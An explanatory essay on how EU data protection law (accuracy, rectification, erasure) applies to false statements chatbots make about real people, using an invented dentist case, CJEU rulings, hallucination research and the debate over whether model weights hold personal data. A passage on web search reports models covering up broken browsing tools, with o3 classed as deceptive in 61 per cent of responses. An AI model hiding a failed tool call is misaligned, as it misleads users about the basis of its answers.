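# Accuracy, rectification and erasure duties for false statements that AI models make about people

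## What the law requires and where a model's statements come from

In the European Union, the main data protection law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations to keep information about people accurate and to correct or delete it when it is wrong. In a customer file or a population register, an employee can find the wrong entry and change it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements about real people, and often there is no such entry to change. Since 2023, regulators and courts in several countries have had to work out what the law requires of the companies that run these systems, while computer scientists have tested what the companies could do.

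In an invented example, Ms A is a dentist in an EU country. People who ask a chatbot about her read that the dental authority struck her off the professional register. It never did, and her registration is in order. A few patients cancel their appointments, one of them tells her why, and Ms A writes to the company behind the chatbot to ask for a correction.

### The duties, article by article

The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the data subject. The statement about Ms A qualifies even though it is false. The Court of Justice of the EU, the Union's highest court, confirmed this principle in December 2025 in *Russmedia*, where it held that claims about a woman's sex life were personal data whether true or not. According to Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*,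 an unknown user of an online marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented her as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The marketplace took it down within an hour of her complaint, but copies stayed up on other sites, and she sued over her image, her reputation and her data. The definition of personal data seems fairly unlikely to change for now. EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a reform of the GDPR, in October 2026, and according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the definition as it is.

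The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In *Russmedia*, the Court interpreted this term broadly. The marketplace had not written the advertisement, but its terms of use let it copy, modify and pass on what users posted, and the Court held it jointly responsible. The marketplace also could not rely on the exemption from liability that EU law gives to hosts of other people's content. Some of the Court's requirements, such as checks before publication, depended on the fact that data about sex life is specially protected. Ms A could not simply rely on those parts of the ruling, because data about a professional sanction does not have that special protection.

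In Ms A's case, the obvious controller is the company that trained the model and runs the chatbot, but there may be others. The training course *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* points out, in its chapter *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, that businesses that build someone else's model into their own service keep their GDPR duties but typically cannot alter the model. For example, a dental booking website could owe Ms A a correction that only the model's supplier can make.

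The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, take "reasonable" to mean that a controller may weigh cost and resources. They also stress that the controller must act on its own initiative, so in principle the company should not wait for Ms A's letter. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies.

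Article 12 governs the company's reply, which is due within one month of receiving the letter. The company can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many requests to handle, but it must tell her so, with reasons, within the first month. It may not charge her unless it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her where she can complain. If it has reasonable doubts about who is writing, it may ask for further proof of identity. This check matters with a chatbot because a rival posing as her could otherwise change what thousands of users read about her.

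Ms A might start with Article 15, the right of access. It entitles her to know whether the company processes data about her, to receive a copy of that data, and to learn the purposes of the processing, the recipients and any available information about the source, which is probably what she most wants to know.

Article 16, the right to rectification, lets Ms A have inaccurate data about her corrected without undue delay. Unlike Article 5(1)(d), it does not mention reasonable steps, an important difference when the correction is technically hard. She can also have incomplete data completed, taking into account the purposes of the processing, if necessary through a supplementary statement. In a paper file, that is a note clipped to the page. Häuselmann and Custers point out that such a statement adds what is missing rather than replacing what is wrong, and that nobody is sure exactly what it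 obliges the controller to do. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent might be a fixed sentence under every answer about Ms A, but it is unclear whether that would be enough. The *Sample letter GDPR rectification request* on datarequests.org, with its blank space under the words "Please make the following changes", shows how much the right developed around records.

National law can narrow the right to rectification. *The right to rectification*, a page by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, mentions limits for important public interests and a separate provision that balances rectification against freedom of expression.

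Article 17 lists the grounds for erasure, and inaccuracy alone is not one of them. Ms A would have to argue that the company processes the statement unlawfully because it breaches the accuracy principle, or first object under Article 21. She can object when the company justifies its processing by "legitimate interests", meaning its own or someone else's interests where hers do not outweigh them. Companies that train on web pages have little else to rely on because, as G'sell (2025) observes in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, they can hardly collect consent from the millions of people those pages mention. After an objection, the company must stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override hers or needs the data for legal claims. If it has no overriding grounds, she can also demand erasure. Article 17 has exceptions, though, for freedom of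 expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

Two smaller provisions apply during and after the dispute. Under Article 18(1)(a), Ms A can have the data restricted while the company checks whether it is accurate, which means the company may keep the data but do little else with it. A chatbot would presumably have to withhold the claim during the check. Article 19 then obliges the company to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about any correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The company must also name those recipients if she asks. The users who read that she had lost her licence are recipients in the ordinary sense, but finding them would mean searching other people's conversations.

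If the company does nothing, Ms A can complain to the national data protection regulator (the supervisory authority) where she lives or works, or where the infringement took place. A non-profit organisation can complain on her behalf. If the company's main EU establishment is in another country, that country's regulator usually leads the case under the "one-stop-shop" arrangement. Regulators can order a company to rectify or erase data, restrict or ban the processing, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eunews reported that, under a March 2024 Court of Justice ruling, a regulator that finds an infringement must remedy it even if the person concerned has made no request. Ms A can also take the company to court directly and claim compensation for distress as well as lost income. If the regulator rejects her complaint, she can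 challenge that decision in court. SCL notes in *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies are contrary to GDPR* that the court must be able to review the decision in full.

Defamation law, by contrast, protects reputation rather than the accuracy of data, and in many countries companies as well as people can sue under it. Its remedies are damages and injunctions against repeating the statement, and it imposes no general duty to keep information accurate.

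### How the Court of Justice reads accuracy and proof

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his marked script under data protection law. The examining body refused, and the Irish regulator agreed that the script was not personal data. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). It held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that both the answers and the examiner's comments related to Mr Nowak. The case was decided under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the directive's accuracy clause was almost the same as the GDPR's.

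Although the script was the candidate's personal data, the Court said he could not demand that someone correct his wrong answers. Its reason, which has shaped the law since, was that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which the controller collected it. An exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, and his mistakes are part of that record. The script would be inaccurate if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers or the comments did not record what the examiner really thought.

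G'sell considers it unresolved how far a chatbot's outputs might escape strict compliance with the accuracy principle. A provider could argue that its model exists to generate plausible text, that it warns users about errors, and that a false sentence therefore serves its purpose as well as a true one. G'sell cites a May 2024 report that lends some support to a version of this argument. In it, the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators, described the purpose of the processing as training ChatGPT and "not necessarily to provide factually accurate information". But the Board also wanted to distinguish data that goes into a model from data that comes out, and it maintained that the accuracy principle continues to apply.

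*Nowak* does not seem to help the provider much. Mr Nowak's exam script was meant to record his own errors. The statement that Ms A lost her licence records nothing about her and looks much more like the mixed-up exam papers. Häuselmann and Custers, who call the Court's approach "relative accuracy", would set a high standard where data can harm someone's chances of a job or a loan and a low one for film recommendations. A statement about a dentist's right to practise should surely have to meet the high standard.

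A little over seven years later, the *Deldits* case applied the same test under the GDPR. An Iranian refugee had obtained asylum in Hungary in 2014 based on medical certificates stating that he had been born female and that his gender identity was male. The asylum register still listed him as female, and in 2022 the authority refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The Court of Justice of the EU left it to the Hungarian court to check the entry against its purpose, according to the Court's own summary of the judgment, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025). If that purpose was to identify the person, the entry would seem to refer to the gender he lived in. An entry's purpose can be disputed, however. In a later Hungarian case summarised by EU Law Analysis (2026), a claimant relied on *Deldits* to change another register and argued that its entry recorded "sex", not "sex at birth".

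The Court held in *Deldits* that a person asking for rectification may have to supply "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to show the error, but that a state may never insist on surgery. A medical certificate could be enough. For Ms A, the equivalent would be an extract from the dental register, which she can get in an afternoon.

The closest precedent for information that a machine provides about a named person is a search engine case, *TU and RE v Google*. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles that they said made false claims about them. Google declined, partly because it could not tell whether the articles were accurate. According to *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* (2022), a summary of the judgment from the Court of Justice of the EU, the person must establish that the information, or more than a minor part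 of it, is "manifestly inaccurate". They need only provide evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find. Google cannot require them to win a case against the website first, but it does not have to investigate the claim itself. If the evidence makes the error obvious, Google must remove the link, and freedom of expression is no defence when more than a minor part of the content is false. If the error is not obvious, Google may refuse. The person can then turn to a regulator or a court, and Google must warn users about those proceedings once it knows of them.

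The analogy between a chatbot and a search engine is loose, though providers would have reason to like it because it would leave Ms A to act first. Google linked to articles that other people had written, and the Court was weighing the public's interest in finding them, whereas a chatbot's sentence about Ms A may have no author. For similar reasons, Häuselmann and Custers give the "manifest inaccuracy" standard little weight outside its setting. They do accept a split burden of proof, in which the controller has to show that it complies with the accuracy principle, while a person who wants a particular item replaced must provide objectively verifiable evidence for the new version.

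That is easy for Ms A, because the matter can be checked in a register. If the chatbot had called her a careless dentist, or predicted that she would lose her licence next year, she would have had much more trouble, because the Court has excluded mere value judgements from what counts as inaccurate and nobody can verify a prediction in advance. She would also have to find out about the statement. Chatbots answer other people in private, and the statement about her came to light only because one patient mentioned it.

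The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same Article 16, but as Woods explains, Court of Justice judgments from after 2020 do not bind British courts, so *Nowak* is the only binding authority of the three.

### How a chatbot's answer comes about

The remedies Ms A can get depend on where the false statement came from, and finding that out requires tracing how the model produced its answer from the beginning.

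The provider first collects training data: web pages, books, computer code, often a large part of what is publicly available in a language. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model itself is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. During training, it takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software compares this with the token that really did come next and nudges the weights so that the real one would have scored higher. Over the whole collection it tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

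loss = −Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The sum does not measure truth, so a spiteful blog post about Ms A counts as much as the official register, and counts for more if the collection contains ten copies of it. After training, the model needs only its weights to run, and the provider could delete the texts. The right prompt can still retrieve some of their content, as whole passages or facts, which is called memorisation. Regulators disagree on whether the weights therefore contain personal data.

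Further training then adjusts the same weights using example answers, human ratings and automatically graded exercises. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and sometimes responds "I don't know".

When a user asks about Ms A, the system combines the question with the provider's hidden instructions, and the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Suppose that after "In 2021 the dental authority" the model gives the token "struck" a probability of 5 per cent. Roughly one in twenty answers that reach those words will then contain the claim that the authority struck her off. Ms A could ask the question herself several times and see nothing wrong.

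Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. They send a query to a search engine and give the model the resulting pages along with the user's question. The answer can then draw on pages published after training ended, and an error in it can come from a page or from a garbled summary of one. Finally, the provider may run an output filter, which is software outside the weights that inspects an answer and blocks or changes it.

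A duty of accuracy could apply to the training data, the weights or the output. The provider can search the training data for Ms A's name and delete a false page, much as it would with an ordinary file, but this doesn't change a model already trained on that page. The weights contain no separate entry for her. Whatever makes "struck" likely after her name is spread over numbers that the model also uses to produce countless other sentences, so the provider would have to train a new model or find some way to alter the old one. The harm occurs in the output, which is plainly text about an identifiable person. A filter can block the false sentence there without changing the model, but the model will still tend to produce it.

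G'sell argues that compliance "appears unattainable" because nobody can verify the accuracy of training data on such a scale or systematically correct a model's outputs. That is too strong a reading of Article 5(1)(d), which requires reasonable steps, not a model that never errs. Stopping one known falsehood about one named dentist is also far easier than preventing all falsehoods. The argument has more force against Article 16, which gives Ms A a right to correction regardless of how difficult it is.

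Much also depends on whether the falsehood had a source. If a patient wrote on a blog that Ms A had lost her licence and the chatbot repeated it, the page can be removed from the next training set or from the search results, and Ms A can pursue the blogger separately. If the authority struck off another dentist with the same name and the model confused the two women, the source is accurate and should stay where it is. Only the link to Ms A is wrong, as with the swapped exam papers in *Nowak*.

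It is also possible that no text says Ms A lost her licence. In that case, the model had little information about her and produced the sentence by continuing with words that often follow a dentist's name and the word "register". An invention that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The company will find nothing to delete in its training data and has no source to disclose under Article 15. It has to make any correction in the model's weights or in its output.

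## Why models get facts about people wrong, and how often

Inventions like the one about Ms A are easy to provoke. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of their first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

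"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which three chatbots, without web search, were asked for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he wrote at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 respectively, and two of them named the wrong university. Kalai has published for more than twenty years, so a model has far more text to learn from about him than about most people. Even a wrong birthday has led to a formal complaint against OpenAI.

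The three different dates suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had no date for him at all. If it had picked up a wrong date from a web page, it would probably have repeated that date.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as true when the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. They prove that, apart from some small corrections, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes. A model can learn to sort good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns. But a person's birthday cannot be worked out from their name, so a model that was not trained on the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

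How often models get facts about people wrong depends on how many people the training text barely mentions. Suppose someone draws ten statements about birthdays from the web. Five are about Einstein, three are about a singer, and two are about people who each appear only once. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses the people mentioned once as a proxy for those the sample missed. It estimates that the chance of the next statement being about somebody new equals the share of statements about people mentioned once, here 20 per cent.

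For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are single mentions, and *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. After the first stage of training, δ should be small, because otherwise just rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

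With 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 per cent are single mentions, and 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. The model must then get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong, less δ. With one million statements, the minimum drops to about 8 per cent. With ten thousand, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model can get close to the bound. In the 100 million example, such a model need not get much more than 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

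These percentages are averages over everyone mentioned in the text, weighted by how often each person is mentioned. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, so the errors fall mostly on people with few mentions or none. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, similarly reports that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. The test does not cover people, but an unknown person's name seems a fairly close parallel.

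The bound does not directly apply to Ms A's licence. Whether the authority struck her off is a yes-or-no question with one wrong answer, so *E* is 1, the second term is 2, and the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with few options. A model could also be right about most dentists by always answering no, since few lose their licences. The danger is probably greater when a user asks why Ms A lost hers, because there are many plausible reasons and the question already contains the false claim that she lost it.

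Providers can, in principle, avoid such errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound, and its title suggests that errors are unavoidable, but the 2025 paper limits the claim to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of language, but that would give Ms A no reason to object.

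Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a model's weights during training, seems well suited to data protection but may make models get more facts about people wrong. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that it increases hallucinations. This fits the arithmetic above, because such training keeps a model from learning facts that appear in only one record. The paper counts any claim without support in the training data as a hallucination, even if the claim happens to be true. Under the GDPR, a lucky guess about Ms A would be accurate, while a false rumour repeated faithfully from the training data would not.

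### Tests that reward a guess

Further training is partly meant to stop models from inventing such facts, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of the problem to how the industry grades its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

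OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, compares two of the company's models to show how guessing increases errors. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first. However, gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave.

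Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With a target of 90 per cent, an error loses nine points. If a model's answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it scores better by declining, which earns zero. They argue that established tests should adopt this rule, because another specialised hallucination test would change little while the others still reward guessing.

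The incentive is real, but the case for it rests on how the tests are scored. Stronger evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and comparing the false statements they make about people.

### When a name seems familiar

Models decline some questions about people, and researchers have partly traced how. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises a 2025 finding by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, but names it has learned about activate "known entity" features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that suppress the refusal and allow an answer. Anthropic hypothesises that many hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no facts to go with it.

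Experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, support the idea that such features cause the behaviour. When researchers strengthened or weakened similar features, the model refused to answer questions about familiar names or invented details about unfamiliar ones. The features existed before the model's chat training, which seems to have repurposed them.

Familiarity is a poor guide to accuracy, though. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the recognition mechanism worked the same way for this error as for true facts. Ms A might share a name with a well-known surgeon, or appear in a dozen conference programmes that list only her name. Either could make her name familiar enough for a model to answer instead of refusing. If Anthropic's hypothesis is right, models could be more likely to make false statements about people with a slight public presence than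 about people with none.

### PersonQA and the newer figures

OpenAI has a test specifically about people, PersonQA, which consists of questions and publicly available facts. The company reported results in April 2025 in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a system card being the safety document that it publishes with a model. The card gives the share of correct answers and the share of hallucinations. The two do not add up to 100 per cent, so the remainder is presumably questions that the model declined. On that assumption, the last two columns follow from the first two:

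| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, although it is newer and generally stronger. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, but said more research was needed. It said o4-mini's result was due to its size, because smaller models know less about the world.

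Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted at the time that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. OpenAI's short description omits how many people the test covers and how well known they are. A test built on publicly available facts can hardly include many private individuals. The published rate also doesn't separate trivial errors from serious ones, so a wrong birthplace may count the same as an invented criminal conviction. Someone in Ms A's position can learn little from the rate about her own risk, which is probably higher.

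The PersonQA figures are also old, and OpenAI has since taken o3 and o4-mini out of production. Its later system cards describe large improvements, mostly on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used three sets of open-ended prompts, including one that asks for biographies of notable people, and found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On the short questions of SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 40 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for o3.

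In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60 per cent lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. The prompts were fact-heavy chats, chats in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. None of these categories is specifically about people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again used conversations that users had flagged, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured how often the new model repeated the error a user had reported, which is close to what Ms A would want to know after writing her letter. But OpenAI first removes identifying details from these conversations, and those may well include the names needed to test for errors about people.

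The launch announcement for Astra included an overall hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate was first 4.2 per cent, against 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours OpenAI changed the figures to 2 and 9.4 per cent, and it later restored the original ones. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

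Other companies' models also answer more factual questions correctly than they used to. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of the OpenAI test. However, the test covers general knowledge, so the score provides little evidence of how the model responds to a name that rarely appeared in its training data.

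### What web search changes

OpenAI ran PersonQA without web search. It wrote in its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) that it expected browsing to improve results on some tests of this kind, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. In the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI found the more than fivefold drop in errors whether browsing was on or off, so search was not the only reason for the improvement.

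Search should help most where a good page about the person exists. If the dental register is online and the search engine finds Ms A's entry, the chatbot can read that her registration is in order. If it finds only another dentist with the same name, the answer may come with a link and still be wrong. If it finds nothing, the model must again rely on what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

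Some models have also covered up failed searches. When OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool, it classed 61 per cent of o3's responses as deceptive, against 11 per cent for gpt-5-thinking. In a similar test a year later, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT browses by default, but many businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models do not use browsing. The dental booking website might therefore give worse answers about Ms A than ChatGPT does, even though both use the same model.

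### What this means for "reasonable steps"

A provider accused of breaching the accuracy principle may have a low average error rate but a high one for obscure people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about people. Of these, 950 concern famous people and are wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 50 concern obscure people and are wrong 40 per cent of the time. About 30 answers are wrong, an average of 3 per cent, and two-thirds of the errors are about obscure people. The GDPR protects Ms A's data as fully as a film star's, so the low average is a weak defence to her complaint.

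A reasonable first step would be to measure the problem where it is worst. Canadian regulators who investigated ChatGPT found a lack of testing for accuracy about people. Such a test does not look very difficult. A provider could draw a few thousand names from public professional registers, ask its model about each person's professional standing, include some questions with a false premise, and compare the answers with the registers. This would require processing more personal data, but the data is already public and the provider could delete it afterwards.

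Training a model to decline more often also seems reasonable, since on SimpleQA it reduced errors by 49 percentage points and correct answers by only 2. The confidence threshold for answering could be higher for an accusation of misconduct than for a film credit. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical in general to match penalties to real-world harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. A cruder rule might still work, such as requiring a source before the chatbot states that a named person committed an offence or lost a licence.

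A chatbot that refused every question about little-known people would also withhold true reports, such as those about a corrupt local official, so freedom of information weighs against a blanket refusal. The rule about sources would avoid much of this loss of information, since reports of real misconduct have usually appeared somewhere.

Providers could also check for invented details by asking the model the same question several times before it answers the user, and withholding details that change between attempts. This would have caught the three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai, but it would not catch a rumour about Ms A that the model had learned from ten copies of the same blog post, because the model would probably repeat it every time.

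## Whether a model's weights contain personal data

Repeating a question several times can expose an invented detail and help to show whether a statement about someone is stored in the weights, which affects how much of the system Ms A can have corrected. Her rights to rectification and erasure apply to personal data, so if the weights contain personal data about her, she can ask the company to change the model itself. Otherwise, her rights cover only the text that goes into and comes out of the chatbot. Anyone who publishes, downloads or stores a model that contains personal data also needs a legal basis for doing so.

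### The Hamburg regulator's argument

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that weights contain no personal data. The Commissioner concluded that the GDPR does not cover merely storing a model, and that people's rights apply only to the input and output of the system built around the model, not to the model itself. On this view, a company could also lawfully use a model whose developer broke data protection law in training it. Denmark's regulator had already compared models to statistical reports in 2023.

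The technical argument rests on tokens, the pieces into which the software splits text. In the Commissioner's example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "gel" and "ogen". None of these is specific to Mia Müller. "Ogen" also ends "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in personal data), and "gel" also begins "gelb" ("yellow"). The model retains relationships between tokens from its training, for example that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", as in "Mühe" ("effort"). The Commissioner regards such relationships as patterns of the language that have lost any reference to a particular person. The model therefore composes a sentence about Mia Müller anew each time, rather than retrieving it like a database entry.

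The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data. According to the Commissioner, each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, but a token does not.

Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce training text, including personal details. The Commissioner answers that some of these matches could be coincidence, and that ruling this out requires comparing the output with training data, which developers rarely publish. One well-known attack cost about 200 dollars in queries, but that figure excludes the expertise required and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Under the GDPR, a means of identifying a person counts only if someone is reasonably likely to use it. The Commissioner doubts that such attacks meet this test, and adds that deliberately bypassing a developer's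 safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

Ms A would still have a remedy. In one of the Commissioner's examples, someone types their name into a chatbot and gets false information. The organisation running the chatbot must then give that person access to the input and output, rectify them and, where applicable, erase them. But the accuracy principle would not apply to the model. A company that reliably blocked the sentence about Ms A would have done enough, even if the model still tended to produce it.

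### Objections to the Hamburg paper

The Swiss law firm VISCHER objected almost at once. Its *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) criticises the Commissioner for examining single tokens and ignoring what the model does with them together. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, gives Donald Trump's date of birth as 14 June 1946 even when a user queries the model directly rather than through ChatGPT. In a later post, *The right of access to large language models* (2024), the firm compares a model to a JPEG picture of a page of text, which anyone can read even though no single pixel contains a letter. The Commissioner's argument from tokens also seems to imply that a typed personnel file contains no personal data, since the file consists of a few dozen different characters, none of which relates to an employee.

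In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that some language models are themselves personal data. They point out that the GDPR covers information in any format, including files that people can read only with software. Anyone can query a model about a named person, which they can't do with a statistical report.

In another experiment, they edited the weights of GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights. Before the edit, it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterwards it answered "Macron", and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. This counts against the Commissioner's claim that nobody can adjust particular weights without endangering the whole model. However, the edited model still answered "Trump" to a differently worded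 question about the president, which suggests that this kind of edit may not reliably correct a fact.

This does not mean that a model retains everything it was trained on. VISCHER calculates that GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, about 1/128 of the roughly 45 terabytes of text used to train it. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. The dispute is over whether what a model retains includes information about identifiable people, which seems very likely for someone as widely discussed as Trump.

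The Hamburg regulator may now share this view. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a page about Meta's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, it warned that models "irrevocably" incorporate training data. That is compatible with the earlier paper, since a text can influence the weights without leaving any information about a person in them. But Pesch (2025), a law professor in Erlangen, reports in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that, according to two independent sources, the regulator expressly gave up the earlier paper's position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's training. Pesch was responding to a consultation by Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), which had stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data.

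### The European test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model's weights contain personal data. The Board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), concluding that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and that people may be able to extract it.

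Some models can never count as anonymous. The Board's examples are a model tuned to mimic someone's voice and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. Whether a general chatbot belongs in this group is debatable. A company that tests its models on biographical questions without web search, as OpenAI did with PersonQA, may find it hard to argue that such answers are only a by-product.

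For all other models, a company that claims its model is anonymous has to meet two conditions. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every individual in the training data, so a low average likelihood would not be enough.

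The Board gives no figure for "insignificant". It takes the word from earlier judgments, including *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses. In that case, the Court of Justice called a risk insignificant if identifying someone was illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The Hamburg Commissioner relied on the same paragraph of *Breyer*, so the two disagree mostly about the facts. The Commissioner considered an expert attack that has to be checked against secret training data, whereas the Board also counts an ordinary user who comes across personal data in a normal conversation.

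Regulators are to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. They should consider what was in the training data, who has access to the model, how much an attack would cost and what technology is available, including attacks on the weights themselves. A model on a company's internal network may need less testing than one that anybody can download. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as records of how it selected and filtered its data, any use of differential privacy, and the results of simulated attacks. A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. If the documents do not support the claim of anonymity, the regulator can find a breach of the accountability principle.

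The Board also disagrees with Hamburg about models that a developer trained without a valid legal basis. A regulator can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the training data. If partial deletion is impossible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. If the developer later uses the model itself, the breach counts against it when a regulator weighs its legitimate interests against those of the people concerned. A business that uses someone else's model, such as the dental booking website, should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The breach stops mattering for later use only if the developer can show that the model is anonymous.

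The Opinion contains no ruling on accuracy, and a court could reject it because the Board's opinions are guidance. But regulators have started to use it, and the French regulator has based its own guidance on it.

### Measuring which facts a model ties to a person

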